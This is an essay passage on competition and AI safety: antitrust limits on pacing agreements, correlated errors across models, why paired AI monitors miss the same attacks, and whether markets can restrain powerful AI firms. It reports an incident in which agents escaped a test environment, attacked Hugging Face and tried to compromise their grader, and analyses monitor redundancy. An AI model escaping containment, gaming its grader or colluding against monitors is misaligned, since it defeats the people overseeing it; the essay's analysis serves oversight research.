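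Competition law makes some coordination risky. An agreement among rivals to stop releasing products resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict supply, which courts ordinarily condemn without weighing its benefits, according to Lawfare. Existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such an agreement, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). But safety talks may not need an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

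Both explanations could be true, since a limit on new models could make everyone safer and also preserve the leaders' advantage. Anthropic delayed its own next model without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei's proposed rules would exempt smaller companies, which is some evidence against a purely selfish motive. Still, a newcomer would have to meet the rules as soon as it reached the frontier, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply. It also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which would fail Madison's test of independence.

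Whichever explanation is right, the comparison with an ordinary competitive market fails. If the companies are trapped, competition rewards carelessness, and if they want protection, a few firms are strong enough to shape the rules for everyone else. A public authority that set the limits and chose the evaluators would address both problems better than a private agreement. It would also have to consult companies behind the frontier, or the leading companies could influence it too.

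### Models that make the same mistakes

A customer who distrusts one AI model can switch to another or use a second model to check the first, but this helps only if the models fail in different ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and the same basic design.

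These correlations probably overstate how many flaws the models share. If three good forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three miss in the same direction, although none has reasoned badly. Some models may also have seen the answers to some test questions in training.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the first difficulty by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. With four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. The study finds substantial correlation, especially between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. More accurate models also have more similar errors. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but become worse at catching each other's remaining ones.

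Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If the correlation between their misses is *c*, the chance that both miss the same action is

0.1<sup>2</sup> + *c* × 0.1 × 0.9.

With no correlation, the two monitors both miss only 1% of attacks. At a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 5.5%. At 0.75 they both miss 7.75%, so the second monitor catches less than a quarter of the attacks that the first one misses. The forecasting results are not an estimate of the correlation *c* for monitors, because monitors do a different job. Developers would have to measure how often two monitors miss the same planted attack, and choose pairs that rarely do.

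AI agents may also work together when people want them to check one another. In the July incident, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment. Roughly 95% ran one internal OpenAI model, and the rest ran another OpenAI model. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, and they tried to compromise the system grading them, according to Holland & Knight. Models from competing companies might behave more independently. But a market with ten brands offers little protection if all ten would make the same mistake or join the same attack. In that case, human inspectors and simpler software would be more useful checks.

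### Who would enforce the contracts

Buyers and sellers can rely on their agreements because a government stronger than either party will enforce them. Suppose the owner of an AI system wants a farm that the farmer values at 100 units. Ordinarily, the AI's owner must offer at least 100. But if the AI's owner could seize the farm at a cost of 10, and nobody could punish the theft, he would have no reason to offer more than 10. The farmer might still sign a contract and receive a payment, but this would be closer to extortion than to trade.

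The East India Company shows that a private firm can reach such a position. In 1765, after defeating the Mughal emperor's forces, it obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by the early nineteenth century its army of around 260,000 men was about twice the size of Britain's. Indian merchants and weavers had little hope that the local government would protect them from it. The British state did not take over the company's powers until 1858, and it then governed India for its own ends.

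An AI company could become stronger than a state without matching the size of its army if the company's systems controlled the state's communications, weapons or banks. It might then ignore a tax, a licensing rule or a court order to pay damages, or refuse to pay dividends on citizens' shares. Contracts written in software would not solve this problem, because they can transfer digital money automatically but cannot make anyone hand over a data centre.

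Several owners of powerful AI might enforce contracts among themselves, since each could retaliate against a cheat. They would have much less reason to protect people who owned nothing they needed. For now, governments are stronger than AI companies, as Anthropic showed when it obeyed the order to cut off foreigners' access to its best models. A market in powerful AI therefore depends on governments staying stronger, so it cannot replace political control.

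### Competition for safety and access

Amodei thinks competition can also push companies towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

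His evidence is his own experience of hiring. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that its lead also speeds up the field. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals both to adopt its safety practices and to build superintelligence sooner. A faster race might be tolerable if those practices would prevent most disasters, but if they fall far short, the extra speed does more harm than Anthropic's example does good.

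Rivals can also examine one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint safety evaluation in 2025, but only of models they had already released. That limit matters because most of the agents in the July incident ran a model that OpenAI had not released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that uncertainty about competition law may discourage companies from cooperating further. Clearer rules on sharing safety tests would let rivals look for such dangers earlier without letting them agree on prices or release dates.

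It is easier to credit competition with widening access. Developers that release open weights give people an alternative to the largest companies, and customers who dislike one assistant's politics can choose another. But the leading companies' interests still conflict with their customers'. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign July's open letter in support of open-weight models. The company said it had never sought to ban them, but it did want a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. Distillation makes capable AI more affordable, but it also spreads capabilities to developers who may leave out the original's safeguards.
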